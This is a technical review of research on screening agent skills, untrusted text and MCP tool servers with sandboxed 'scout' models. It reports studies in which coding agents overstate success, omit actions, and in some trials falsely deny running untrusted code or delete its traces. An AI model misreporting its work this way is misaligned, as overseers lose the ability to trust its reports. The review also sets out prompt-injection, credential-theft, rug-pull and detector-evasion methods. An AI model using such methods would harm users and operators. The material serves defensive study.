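In their main test, Ji and colleagues ran SkillDetonate on 150 malicious skills from a collection called SkillJect, each in its original form and two disguised forms. It detected 98.0, 96.7 and 95.3 percent of them, an average of 96.7 percent, so the disguises made little difference. It raised three false alarms in 150 tests of harmless skills, a rate of 2 percent. It also detected 89.3 percent of skills disguised with a method developed by other researchers.

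For comparison, the researchers asked the same agent, with the same language model, whether each skill was malicious. It detected about 56 percent and wrongly flagged 14 percent.

Removing the markers lowered the detection rate only from 96.7 to 95.8 percent, but raised false alarms from 2 to 16 percent. Without them, SkillDetonate couldn't distinguish a skill that stole a password from one that read a sensitive file and used the network for an unrelated purpose. When the researchers instead stopped passing new instructions to the agent, detection of skills that unpack themselves during the run fell from 95.3 to 30.0 percent.

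SkillDetonate took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens per skill. Ji and colleagues consider this acceptable for a check that an operator runs once, before installation.

On malicious skills that people had actually published, the detection rate was lower, averaging 87.3 percent across the original and disguised forms. Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes 703 such skills, found in public registries and on sharing sites. Ji and colleagues used the 622 whose attacks they could reproduce in a Linux sandbox. Counting the other 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 77 percent.

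The sample was also very uniform. Of the 703 skills, 86.6 percent had the same kind of malicious behaviour and 81 percent came from two accounts. Cisco's scanner detected 98.6 percent of the 622 skills in their original form, more than SkillDetonate did, but only about 10 percent once they were disguised. The 87.3 percent figure therefore reflects one large campaign more than malicious skills in general.

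### Why it missed attacks

Ji and colleagues examined every published malicious skill that SkillDetonate missed and found three causes. In most cases the agent read the malicious instruction but didn't carry it out, so there was nothing to record. This is a problem of path coverage, the share of a skill's possible behaviours that a test triggers.

In other cases, the attack needed something that was unavailable during the test, such as an account, an access key or the attacker's server. A skill whose server has shut down does nothing in a test, but it could become dangerous again if its author restored the server. The few remaining skills ran past the 15-minute time limit.

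A better-equipped sandbox and a longer limit would help with the last two causes. For the first, Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent that carries out every instruction it reads. They borrow the idea from malware analysis, where researchers force a program to run code it would otherwise skip. Such an agent could reveal many more of the attacks a skill's author had planned, but it wouldn't show how likely the deployed agent was to go along with them, because the two agents would behave differently.

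### When the scout refuses

The same problem arises when the agent recognises an attack and refuses to take part. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a skill that claimed to tidy up reports. The agent inspected one of the skill's scripts, saw that it would collect a file of login details and send it to a remote server, and declined to run it. No data left the sandbox, but Lan and Xiao's system still classified the skill as malicious and noted that the agent had blocked the harm.

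Under Li and colleagues' rules, this run couldn't support an UNSAFE verdict, because the harmful action was never completed. Similarly, in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) call a suspicious skill malicious only when the log contains a concrete trace of harm that they can attribute to the skill.

Requiring a completed effect reduces false alarms, as SkillSentry's 34 percent rate without that check suggests. But if a cautious scout refuses to carry out a dangerous skill's instructions, the skill can look safer than it is. The deployed agent may not refuse, especially if it uses a different model or receives the instruction in the middle of a long task. A script that would steal login details is reason enough for an operator to reject the skill, even if the scout refused to run it.

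Lan and Xiao also partly address the missing accounts and services that caused some of SkillDetonate's misses. They set up fake versions, such as a stand-in for a Gmail command, that record what the skill tries to do. In a test on 50 malicious and 50 harmless skills, their system detected 88 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the harmless ones.

### The agent's own account

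Asking a scout for a report would be the easiest way to learn what happened in a sandbox, but the report could leave out a great deal. Coding agents already finish most jobs with a short report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers had used coding agents for real work, and found that the final report mentioned, on average, about one in eleven of the agent's actions.

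That is reasonable for a summary, since few developers want to read about every file the agent opened. But a scout's operator needs more detail, because stealing a password may take only one or two actions out of a hundred. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the reports with a log that the software around the agent writes automatically. Bühler and colleagues point out that even a log like that can miss what a script does.

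Reports also contain mistakes. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against the agents' records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. In a separate set of claims that agents retracted when users challenged them, the most common fault was overstating success. A scout that reports "the skill worked and I saw no problems" may also be overstating its success.

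Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what a scout would report, in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*. They placed an untrusted file where an agent was likely to run it by accident during a routine data task. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every change to the files. Across 90 trials with 15 models, the untrusted code ran in 62. In 49 of those, the agent finished without reporting the problem.

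Ignorance doesn't fully explain this silence, because the agent had shown some awareness of the risk during the run in 46 of the 62 trials. In three reports, the agent mentioned the suspicious file but denied that it had run. The monitor had recorded 19 executions in one of those trials.

Inspecting the machine afterwards wouldn't have reliably shown whether the untrusted code had run, either. The code left a small file behind each time it ran, but in 10 trials the agent had deleted or overwritten that file by the end. The code was otherwise harmless and all the models used the same simple agent software, so the exact rates may not carry over to real attacks. Even so, the false denials alone show why an operator needs a record that the agent can't edit.

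### Using the account as weak evidence

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's account but gives it less weight than other evidence. The sandboxed agent is told to skip anything dangerous and to write down what it skipped and why. These notes are useful but easy to misread. If the agent writes that it refused to send credentials to a server, that doesn't show that any were sent. The skill may not even have asked for them, since the agent could be responding to a warning about such attacks in the skill's documentation.

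The researchers therefore compare each statement with the package and with separate records of system activity, network traffic and file changes. They score each suspicious behaviour by its severity, up to 100, and multiply the score by a number that reflects the quality of the evidence. For a behaviour of the highest severity, the main cases work out as follows:

| Evidence | Multiplier | Resulting score |
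|---|---|---|
| The agent mentions the behaviour, but nothing specific in the skill supports it | 0.45 | 25, because of a cap |
| The intention appears in a specific part of the skill | 0.70 | 70 |
| The skill contains a dangerous command, which the agent blocked | 0.85 | 85 |
| The sandbox recorded the behaviour | 1.00 | 100 |
| Several independent records confirm it | 1.15 | 100, the maximum |

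The threshold for a malicious result at this stage is 35, so an unsupported statement can't reach it alone, however alarming it sounds, but a blocked command can. Treating blocked commands this way is closer to Lan and Xiao's approach than to Li and colleagues'. The researchers chose the multipliers by judgment and haven't tested how much the results depend on them.

A group of language models then uses the evidence to decide whether the skill is malicious. The researchers tested this on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, varying the information the models received. Given only the skill's contents, the models missed 26 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. Adding the sandbox evidence reduced these errors to 17 and 5. Adding static scan findings as well reduced the misses to 12 and left the false alarms at 5.

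The improvement from the sandbox evidence is large, but the researchers ran each skill only once and didn't test skills designed to evade their system. They also labeled some skills harmless based on a public list, without checking them independently.

One of the five false alarms was a skill called research-lookup. Its instructions were to install a supplier's software by downloading a script and running it immediately, and its code sent an access key to an online service. Both are common in legitimate software, though the first carries some risk. The sandbox evidence scored 27.5, below the threshold, and the system's report described the installation command as harmless. The models still gave the skill a final score of 92 out of 100 and classified it as malware.

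## Letting an expendable model read untrusted text first

A sandbox test like SkillDetonate's is too slow to run on every email, bug report and web page that a company's agents read, and most of these contain no program to run. Their text can still be dangerous because it may include a prompt injection. The scout for this job can be just a language model with no tools, passwords or files, which reads the text before the deployed agent does. An attacker who takes control of this model can only make it write an answer.

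The operator still has to find out whether the text is an attack. Known-answer detection checks whether the model can follow a simple instruction after reading the text. GitHub Next's Canary instead has the model judge the text.

### Known-answer detection

According to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WAInjectBench*, known-answer detection began as a brief suggestion in a social media post. It works like this:

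1. A program generates a secret random string, such as seven letters.
2. It writes an instruction telling the model to repeat the string once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the untrusted text after the instruction and sends both to the model.
4. It searches the model's answer for the string. If the string is missing, the program flags the text.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that uses a sentence from a film review. Given only that sentence, the model returned the secret string. When the text also contained an instruction to judge the sentiment of a second review, the model answered "negative" and left out the string. The added instruction was harmless, but a harmful one could have taken over the model in the same way.

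If k is the secret string, s the instruction that contains it, x the untrusted text and g(…) the model's answer, the decision rule is:

**flag x if k ∉ g(s ‖ x); otherwise, let x through**

Here ‖ joins two pieces of text, and ∉ means "does not appear in". The string must be unpredictable because an attacker who knew it could make it appear in the answer.

A program checks what the model did, so the operator doesn't need the model's opinion of the text. This is an advantage over the written statements of sandboxed agents, which are only weak evidence. But the rule can still raise a false alarm if the model forgets the string because a harmless document is long and distracting. It can also miss an attack that would work on the deployed agent if the model still repeats the string correctly after reading it.

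An early comparison, *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), found that known-answer detection was the most effective of the detectors it tested. Known-answer detection missed attacks when the planted text failed to override the instruction to repeat the string.

### Why DataSentinel uses a gullible model

Developers normally train models to resist prompt injection, but resistance is a drawback in known-answer detection. A detection model that ignores a planted instruction returns the secret string, so the text passes to the deployed agent, which may obey the instruction. Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore trained their detection model to be easier to hijack, which is safe because it has no authority.

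The training is a contest between a simulated attacker and the detector. First, software searches for planted text that would control the deployed model without making the detection model lose the string. Then it adjusts the detection model to lose the string when it reads those texts, but to keep repeating it after clean ones. The adjustment makes this quantity as small as possible:

**−(average ℓ on texts with an attack) + β × (average ℓ on clean texts)**

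The loss, ℓ, is small when the model is likely to answer with the secret string and large when it isn't. The first term rewards the model for failing to answer with the string when there is an attack. The second penalises it for failing to do so when there is no attack. Without the second term, the model could flag everything as an attack. The number β sets the weight of false alarms. Three rounds of this training took about three hours on one graphics processor, which would cost around $0.90 to rent.

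Liu, Jia and colleagues tested the result, called DataSentinel, on 35,700 texts containing nine kinds of attack. It missed at most 7 percent of the attacks in any test and raised almost no false alarms. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model wrongly flagged up to 10 percent of clean texts and missed up to 21 percent of the more sophisticated attacks. DataSentinel took about 1.6 seconds per text, compared with 15.3 seconds for the deployed model to do its task.

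The researchers also tried attacks designed to evade the detector. DataSentinel missed no more than 6 percent of them, except when the attacker's task was the same kind as the user's. When both tasks were to judge whether a review was positive or negative, it missed 87 percent. In such a case, misleading material can be enough to change the model's answer, so the attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction.

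### Later tests

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural weakness that further training can't easily fix. Other researchers have since measured much higher error rates than those first reported.

Liu, Wang and colleagues tested several detectors on attacks against agents that use websites. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model caught none of the attacks. DataSentinel caught 18 percent on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.1 percent. It caught 98 percent of one set of explicit instructions hidden in web pages, but none of the malicious forum posts or the attacks that worked without explicit instructions.

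Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), whose team includes one of DataSentinel's developers, ran a broader test in *PIArena*. The first three rows below are averages over 13 collections of questions, documents and code, and the other rows are from tests built for agents.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Attacks that succeeded with DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|
| Several standard tricks combined | 72% | 12% |
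| A plain request planted in the text | 56% | 26% |
| Text rewritten in response to the defence | 99% | 45% |
| InjecAgent | 29% | 2% |
| AgentDojo | 42% | 32% |
| AgentDyn | 40% | 39% |
| WASP | 37% | 25% |

DataSentinel clearly helped in most of these tests, but on AgentDyn it made almost no difference. It also raised many false alarms on long documents. The system refused to answer whenever DataSentinel flagged a document, so the deployed model's average score fell from 74 to 55 percent with no attack present. On one task, finding the right passage in a long text, it fell from 100 to 8 percent.

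Legitimate instructions also cause false alarms. *PVDetector* (2026) tested DataSentinel on requests that users might type to a recipe assistant, and DataSentinel flagged 37 to 40 percent of the acceptable ones. Screening documents is a different task, but documents can also contain legitimate instructions. Skills consist largely of instructions, so known-answer detection is probably a poor way to screen them.

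Other detectors have similar problems to DataSentinel's. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen, mostly small models trained to label text as an attack or not. With the false-positive rate held at 1 percent, one detector caught 95 percent of the attacks in one benchmark and 2 percent in another. At its normal setting, the same detector scored a message confirming a password change as almost certainly an attack. The best detector for agents caught 82 percent of attacks in one agent benchmark and all attacks in the other, but only 38 percent in a benchmark of emails, tables and code. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, likewise found that no detector was best in all settings.

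Known-answer detection is therefore still useful for flagging text that contains explicit instructions, and it takes little compute. The 2026 results don't support using it alone to decide what a powerful agent may read. An operator would need to test it on the kind of text the agent receives, including plenty of harmless text.

### The Canary gate

Canary can look for harms other than prompt injection. The operator writes a policy that defines "harmful" for the task. Each detection model receives the policy's narrow question and the untrusted text, and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". The deployed agent isn't supposed to see the detection models' reasoning.

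GitHub Next describes an update to a software package that adds a note telling automated reviewers to call the package safe, and a script that runs when someone installs it. The note is the problem under a policy on prompt injection, and the script is the problem under a policy on malicious packages. A clean result therefore covers only the harm the operator asked about.

The standard version of Canary has three inexpensive models vote on whether the text is harmful. Two votes for "harmful" block the text, and two for "harmless" let it through to the more capable agent, which can then examine it in detail. Canary also blocks the text if a model fails to answer properly and neither result gets two votes, since a failed check shouldn't count as permission.

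In GitHub Next's test of 590 inputs, the best group of three inexpensive models missed four harmful inputs, and a single stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, missed three. Neither blocked any harmless inputs. Under GitHub's rates at the time, the group's three calls together cost less than half as much as one call to the stronger model, although they used about two-thirds more tokens. The harmful inputs came from existing collections, so the test doesn't show how Canary would do against an attacker trying to fool it.

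Hijacking a model with planted text normally sets off the alarm in known-answer detection, but in Canary it can make the model vote "harmless". An attacker has to make two models vote this way to get a harmful text through, which is harder if the models come from different developers.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a system that combines the two approaches. It uses fresh random strings to check whether the input can hijack a model, and only then asks a model how safe the input is. If the first check fails because of a technical error, Springdrift treats the result as inconclusive and continues. This keeps the system working during an outage but lets some text through without that check.

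### When a hijacked scout writes the report

A yes-or-no verdict from the scout is often not enough. Suppose an agent handles bug reports for a software company, and a scout summarizes each report for the agent. One report contains a planted instruction to change the company's code. If the instruction takes over the scout, the scout can repeat it in its summary. The agent that reads the summary could then make the change, because it has access to the code and the scout does not.

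*WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) has an isolated agent inspect suspicious tool replies and clean them before a privileged agent sees them. The paper says this agent absorbs any hidden instructions. That is too optimistic if the cleaned reply is ordinary prose, because an attack that controls the isolated agent may also control what it writes. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) more safely assume that an attacker can make a model write anything once it has read the attacker's text.

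The most common solution is to restrict what the scout can write. In *L3M*, the quarantined reader answers a question about a page, such as whether the page reports a fault in a particular part of the software. A program changes any reply other than "yes", "no" or "unclear" to "unclear", and the main agent sees only the resulting word.

An attacker whose page hijacks the reader can therefore only choose which of three words the main agent receives. This gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence per question, provided that nothing else about the call, such as how long it takes, reaches the main agent. The limit applies to each question separately, so ten questions allow up to 59,049 combinations of answers. The limit also doesn't make the answers true, so the main agent may ignore a report of a serious fault if a hijacked reader answers "no".

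Nikolić and colleagues' system allows a wider choice of answers. It replaces the untrusted parts of a web page, such as comments and reviews, with labelled blanks. If the agent needs information from a hidden part, it asks an isolated model a question and specifies whether the answer must be true or false, a number, a date, or an item from a fixed list. The researchers planted instructions on their test pages, and none of the attacks succeeded. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the system, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

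The restriction rules out questions such as "what did the customer complain about?", which need an answer in words. For some tasks on a copy of the programming site GitLab, the researchers let the isolated model return text if the user approved it first. This makes more tasks possible but relies on the user to spot any attack. A wrong number can still do damage, for instance when an agent asks for the total on an invoice and then pays it.

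Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the website's owner is honest and that only some parts of each page are untrusted. But a scout often visits a site because nobody knows whether its owner is honest. The whole page is then untrusted, which would leave little for the agent to see.

### Using records instead of reports

The other answer is to ignore what the scout writes and base the verdict on records it can't change. Li and colleagues' skill tests work this way, and L3M keeps a log that only the surrounding software can write to. Records also help when no attacker is involved, because agents can overstate their success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found false claims of success in only 3 percent of failures in a simulated telecom service where the user could check the result independently.

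A model that only reads opens no files and contacts no servers, so an ordinary system log contains almost nothing about how the text affected it. Known-answer detection gets around this by asking the model to repeat a string, which a program can check. The operator learns whether the model repeated the string, but not what the text said or what the attacker wanted.

Even a reliable log can contain a prompt injection. If a hijacked scout types the attacker's instruction into a command, the log will record the instruction as part of that command. A program can search the log for particular events without any risk of prompt injection, but an agent that reads the log to summarise it faces the same danger as one that reads the scout's report.

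### Choosing a model for the scout

The scout is often a smaller and cheaper model than the deployed agent, and the two may be vulnerable to different texts. Geng and colleagues planted requests in passages that ten models used to answer questions. The attacks succeeded least often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 (31 percent) and most often against GPT-4o (92 percent). If Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the scout and GPT-4o the deployed agent, many attacks would leave the scout unaffected and then succeed against the agent.

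It is safer to use a scout that is easier to fool than the deployed agent. If the scout falls for a text that the deployed agent would have resisted, the operator rejects a text that did contain an attack, which is usually a good decision. But a scout that is often fooled won't necessarily fall for everything the deployed agent would. The deployed agent may understand a language, a code or a complicated argument that the smaller scout model can't follow.

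Liu, Jia and colleagues trained DataSentinel to protect one model, then tested it on attacks designed for four others. It missed at most 1 percent of those attacks. All of these models were freely available, however, and the attacks came from a single method. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't settle whether a small scout can stand in for a much more capable agent.

Using the same model for both jobs doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers tested this on two models that other teams had trained to resist prompt injection, using attacks designed to evade detection. Known-answer detection missed 99 percent of the attacks with the first model and 95 percent with the second. Of the missed attacks, 5 percent succeeded against the deployed copy of the first model and 4 percent against that of the second. A model can ignore a planted instruction when asked to repeat a string but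 obey it when asked to classify a comment. To predict the deployed agent's behaviour, a scout therefore needs the same task as well as the same model.

Several different models can catch more attacks than one, depending on how the operator counts their votes. When Liu, Wang and colleagues combined five detectors and flagged any text that at least one detector flagged, they caught 31 percent of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 1.7 percent. Requiring a majority eliminated the false positives but caught only 6 percent of attacks. Canary also requires a majority but did far better on its own test, probably because its models are more capable and often agree. It can still miss an attack that only one of its three models detects.

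## Tool servers: what can be seen from outside, and changes after approval

The text a tool server sends to an agent can contain a prompt injection, like any other text. The server is also a program that can do things such as read files or pass on the data it receives. How much of this activity a scout's operator can record depends on where the program runs.

### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the same machine as the agent, usually with all of the user's permissions. If the operator starts it in a sandbox, monitoring software can record what it does, as with a skill. A remote server runs on someone else's machine, so the scout sees only the tool descriptions and the replies to its calls.

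A remote server can't open files on the user's machine, so it can steal only what the agent sends it or lets it access, such as a linked email account. But its replies may not show where that data goes next.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing servers locally. It plants unique values in a server's settings, files and arguments, calls the server's tools and searches the replies for those values. It also records attempts to use the network. It recorded one server's configuration tool trying to contact an outside host, though nothing in the tool's description suggested that it went online. A scout calling the same tool on a remote server would have seen no sign of the attempt.

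Of 91 popular server projects that the researchers tried, only 35 completed a basic test, and most of the others failed to build or start. The researchers then ran 33 of the 35 again with more varied calls, and planted values turned up in the replies of 12. Some of these cases were harmless. For example, one server had repeated an invalid argument in its error message. A clean result proves little, because the system detects a planted value only if the server copies it or disguises it lightly. The system also skips tools whose names suggest that they delete or change things.

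Some servers are dangerous because their authors were careless. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, looked for tools that an attacker could trick into returning files they had no reason to read. They put fake credentials outside the folder that each tool needed, then made three runs:

1. They sent a harmful request without a sandbox. The reply had to contain the fake credentials.
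2. They sent an ordinary request in a sandbox that allowed only the files the tool needed. The tool had to work normally.
3. They repeated the harmful request in that sandbox. The credentials had to stay out of the reply.

The second run matters because a sandbox that breaks the tool would also stop the leak. The researchers confirmed 150 cases, 136 of them by finding the exact fake credentials in the reply.

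They also found a flaw in Anthropic's own server for Git, a program that tracks changes to software projects. One tool would add a file from outside the project to the list of pending changes, and its reply only acknowledged the request. The tool for displaying pending changes then returned the file's contents. A scout that tried each tool once, separately, would have missed the problem.

The 150 cases don't show how common such flaws are. The researchers started with a catalogue of 21,097 servers, but only 7,222 were open-source programs they could try to run. Their test also relied mostly on the servers' replies, so it could miss a server that quietly uploaded a file.

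### Trial calls before use

The trial calls in Zhou and colleagues' MCPShield, published in February 2026, work like this by default:

1. A language model reads each tool's name, description and list of arguments, and invents arguments for four trial calls.
2. MCPShield makes the calls, and a model judges each reply separately. It marks a reply as bad if it contains instructions for the agent or doesn't fit the tool's description.
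3. MCPShield divides the number of bad replies by the total number of replies from all the server's tools. If the result is above 0.5, it rejects the server.
4. Otherwise, a model reviews all the descriptions and replies together and decides whether to trust the server.

The agent can then use the server, but MCPShield keeps checking it. It runs each real call in a sandbox, blocks access to files and addresses outside a permitted list, and has a model review the log. After the first five calls, it also checks at every third call whether the server's recent behaviour differs from its behaviour in those five. It treats a change as malicious only if the change conflicts with the tool's description or has risky effects.

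The researchers tested MCPShield on 76 malicious servers with six language models. The ranges below show the lowest and highest average results among the models.

| Test set | Servers | Example of an attack | Caught by trial calls | Caught by all checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSecBench | 12 | Offering a corrupt substitute for an honest tool | 62–100% | 85–100% |
| MCPSafetyBench | 18 | Hiding instructions in a tool's description | 80–100% | 84–100% |
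| DemonAgent | 10 | Returning encoded content and leaving files behind | 28–100% | 72–100% |
| MCP-Artifact | 10 | Falsifying results, such as temperatures | 70–100% | 90–100% |
| Adaptive Attack | 10 | Trying to influence the model that judges the server | 38–100% | 100% |
| Rug Pull | 16 | Turning malicious after several good calls | 2–55% | 79–98% |

On average, agents with no protection withstood 10 percent of the attacks, and agents with MCPShield withstood 95 percent. But trial calls alone caught only about a quarter of the servers that turned malicious later. These servers typically switched at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call, so a short test might end before the switch. Adding the sandbox and the later comparisons raised the share caught to about 90 percent.

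Models that flagged servers more readily also raised more false alarms. With Qwen3 235B, trial calls caught every malicious server in four of the six test sets, but MCPShield wrongly flagged 29 percent of harmless servers, compared with 2 percent with GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual results are multiples of 1/17, which suggests the harmless sample was very small.

These results are for local servers. With a remote server, the operator would not have the sandbox log. MCPShield also marks its trial calls as trials. At least one server in the Adaptive Attack set performed its secret file operations only during unmarked calls, and MCPShield needed the sandbox to catch many of the servers in that set.

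A trial call can do harm even if its arguments are invented. For example, if a payment tool is connected to a real account, a trial payment could move real money. The scout therefore needs its own test account as well as invented data.

### Testing hundreds of live servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested servers on the public internet without access to the machines they ran on, looking for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit. A scout's operator mainly wants to know whether a server will harm the agent, but these weaknesses matter for that too, because an attacker who takes over a badly protected server can use it against every agent that connects.

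No complete list of servers exists, so Padilla combined eleven sources, including software catalogues, directories of MCP servers, search engines for internet-connected machines, and public records of the certificates that websites use for encryption. His software sent each address the message that normally opens an MCP session and kept the addresses that gave a valid answer. Four rounds in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers. He tested 414 of them. The rest refused the test messages, gave unusable answers or had gone offline.

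Padilla defined ten classes of weakness but left out denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a server, because testing for it could disrupt real services. The automated tests produced these counts, and one server can appear in several rows:

| Weakness | Servers flagged |
|---|---|
| No login through OAuth, a standard way to grant access to an account | 380 |
| Accepting malformed messages | 52 |
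| Tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions or change during a session | 47 |
| Running commands hidden in an argument | 38 |
| Accepting arguments that the tool's own rules should exclude | 31 |
| Contacting private network addresses at a caller's request | 29 |
| Returning data from outside the permitted area | 24 |
| Passing prompt injections to the agent in replies | 22 |
| Revealing passwords or access tokens | 18 |
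| Signs of risky software components | 14 |

These figures are rough, because Padilla hasn't measured how often the automated tests are wrong. He checked the more convincing findings by hand and reported 68 flaws to the people who maintained the software. (Whether it is lawful to probe other people's servers like this is a separate question.)

Even a confirmed flaw can rest on indirect evidence. Padilla asked one server to fetch a private address in its own cloud network, where cloud providers often make access credentials available. The reply took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an unreachable address, and from this he concluded that the server could reach the private address. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to connect, but weaker evidence that it could have obtained credentials, a question that the log of a local server would have settled.

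Some of the 380 servers without OAuth, 91.8 percent of those tested, used a fixed password or access key instead. Padilla reports the number of servers that offered tools without requiring any credentials for only one round, in which it was 106 of 464. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share, 40.55 percent of 7,973 live servers. One of these let anyone search more than 5,000 customer records. An agent that stored data on such a server would expose it to strangers even if the server's owner were honest.

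Servers also disappeared quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on July 21, 193 no longer answered as MCP servers three days later. Many were probably temporary test systems. A scout's report can therefore go out of date within days, and a server's address is a poor way to identify what the scout tested.

### Changes after approval

A server's author can change it after a scout tests it and before the deployed agent uses it, so the scout's report may no longer be accurate. Security researchers often call such a change a rug pull. It is an example of an old problem in computer security, the gap between the time of checking and the time of use.

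A local server normally changes through a package update, but the owner of a remote server can change its program at any moment without anyone installing anything. The protocol lets a server notify agents when its list of tools changes, but a dishonest owner can leave out the notice. The notice also covers only the list, so the owner could rewrite the code behind a tool without changing anything the agent sees.

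A package called postmark-mcp did something similar in September 2025. It let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service, and imitated the company's own tool server. According to Koi Security, which exposed it, the package worked as advertised through version 1.0.15. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the package's author controlled. Users were downloading it about 1,500 times a week. The author later removed the package from the public catalogue, but that didn't remove it from machines where people had already installed it.

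Suppose a company had sent a scout to test each version. The scout runs the server in a sandbox, gives it a fake Postmark access key and asks it to send a harmless email. A stand-in for Postmark's service receives the request.

| What the operator checks | Up to version 1.0.15 | Version 1.0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions | Normal | Unchanged |
| Reply to the scout | Email sent | Email sent |
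| Outside addresses contacted | Postmark only | Postmark only |
| Unrelated decoy files | Untouched | Untouched |
| Recipients in the request to Postmark | The person the scout named | That person and a stranger |

The scout would have approved every version up to 1.0.15, and the evidence suggests it would have been right. For version 1.0.16, only the last row shows the attack. A monitor that logged the server's connections but not their contents would have missed it, because the stolen copies were sent through Postmark. To catch it, the operator would have had to log the contents and compare the recipients with the scout's request, or with a control run using the earlier version, much as SkillSentry does for skills.

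If the package's author had run the same code as a remote server, the scout would have seen only the first two rows. It could still have sent an email to an inbox the operator controlled, but recipients can't see that a message was blind-copied to someone else.

### Pinning, comparing and testing again

Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and refusing updates until someone approves them. The operator records the package's checksum, and the computer checks that it still matches. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 wouldn't have received the bad update.

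Pinning guarantees only that the package is the one the scout tested. A harmful routine that stayed dormant during the test is still there, and the package may download new code or instructions when it runs. Pinning also delays fixes. In version 2026.1.14, Anthropic fixed the flaw that let its Git server add outside files, so anyone who pinned an earlier version kept the flaw. And an outsider can't pin a remote server, because its owner decides which version runs.

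An operator can also save the tool descriptions that the scout saw and compare them with the current ones before each session. This works for remote servers and detects malicious instructions added to a description. It would have missed the change to postmark-mcp, which did not alter the descriptions. It can raise false alarms when an honest author corrects a spelling mistake or adds a feature.

Padilla's software listed each server's tools, waited 30 seconds or made a call, and listed them again. This comparison can catch a server that changes its descriptions during a session, but not one that changes them the following week.

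Repeating the whole test can reveal changes in behaviour as well as in descriptions. But if a scout visits a remote server every Monday, a change the owner makes on Tuesday goes untested for almost a week. More frequent tests shorten that period but can't eliminate it. Even a test just before each use can miss a server that becomes malicious only after a certain number of calls, as the servers in MCPShield's Rug Pull set did.

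For a local server, the best arrangement is to pin the approved version and send a scout to test each update before installing it, so that the deployed agent never runs a version the scout hasn't tried. For a remote server, the operator can compare descriptions and repeat the test, but the program may still change between any two calls.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets a computer check who published a package and whether anyone has altered it since. It would have helped against postmark-mcp if users had required a signature from Postmark itself, because the impostor couldn't have produced one. But a signature is still valid if the publisher adds a harmful line to its own package, or if an attacker inserts one before the publisher signs it.

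For *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues wrote 52 releases of tool servers that had valid signatures and worked as advertised but contained hidden code for stealing data. A test with decoys and three calls flagged 28 of them. Once the researchers had disguised the code, a static scan flagged only one. The decoy test missed some releases whose code waited before acting, and some that acted only when a document contained a particular marker.

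Other releases hid stolen data in requests that the tool was supposed to make. Suppose an agent reads scanned documents with a tool that relies on an outside text-recognition service. The agent gives the tool a salary sheet that must stay within the company, and later an invoice that the outside service is allowed to see. Hidden code in the tool keeps the salary sheet in memory and sends it to the service along with the invoice.

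The researchers tried this attack against MCPGuard-Dynamic, Meta's system for restricting the files and destinations that a tool can use. In its stronger configurations, it blocked a separate attempt to send data directly to an unlisted address. But the salary sheet got out in all three trials under every configuration, because it went to an approved address and MCPGuard-Dynamic doesn't restrict which data a tool sends to approved addresses.

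### Limiting the data instead of judging the tool

The researchers' answer is to keep the salary sheet away from any copy of the tool that can contact the outside service. They call the method germline execution, after the biological theory that changes to an animal's body don't pass to its offspring. It works as follows:

1. The system starts the tool without giving it any user data. This clean process serves as the template for later copies.
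2. For each call, the system works out which data each destination may see. It groups destinations with the same permissions.
3. It makes a temporary copy of the tool for each group and gives that copy only the permitted data.
4. A trusted program called a broker handles all network requests. It delivers a request only if it comes from the copy that serves that destination.
5. The system deletes the copies after the call, so they can't carry data into the next one.

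The permissions depend on labels. If ℓ(x) is the set of labels on a piece of data x, and c(d) is the set of labels that destination d may receive, the rule is:

**x may go to d only if ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)**

The symbol ⊆ means that every label in the first set is also in the second. The text-recognition service may receive documents labelled "finance", such as the invoice, but not documents labelled "HR", such as the salary sheet. If a call involves both documents, one copy of the tool gets only the invoice and can contact the service. Another copy gets both documents and can return its result to the agent, but the broker never delivers its requests to the service. The hidden code runs in both copies but cannot send the salary sheet out.

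The researchers tested this and several alternatives with 51 attacks, each repeated three times:

| Protection | Attack runs that leaked data |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 114 of 153 (74.5%) |
| Signature check and labels on the tool's replies | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
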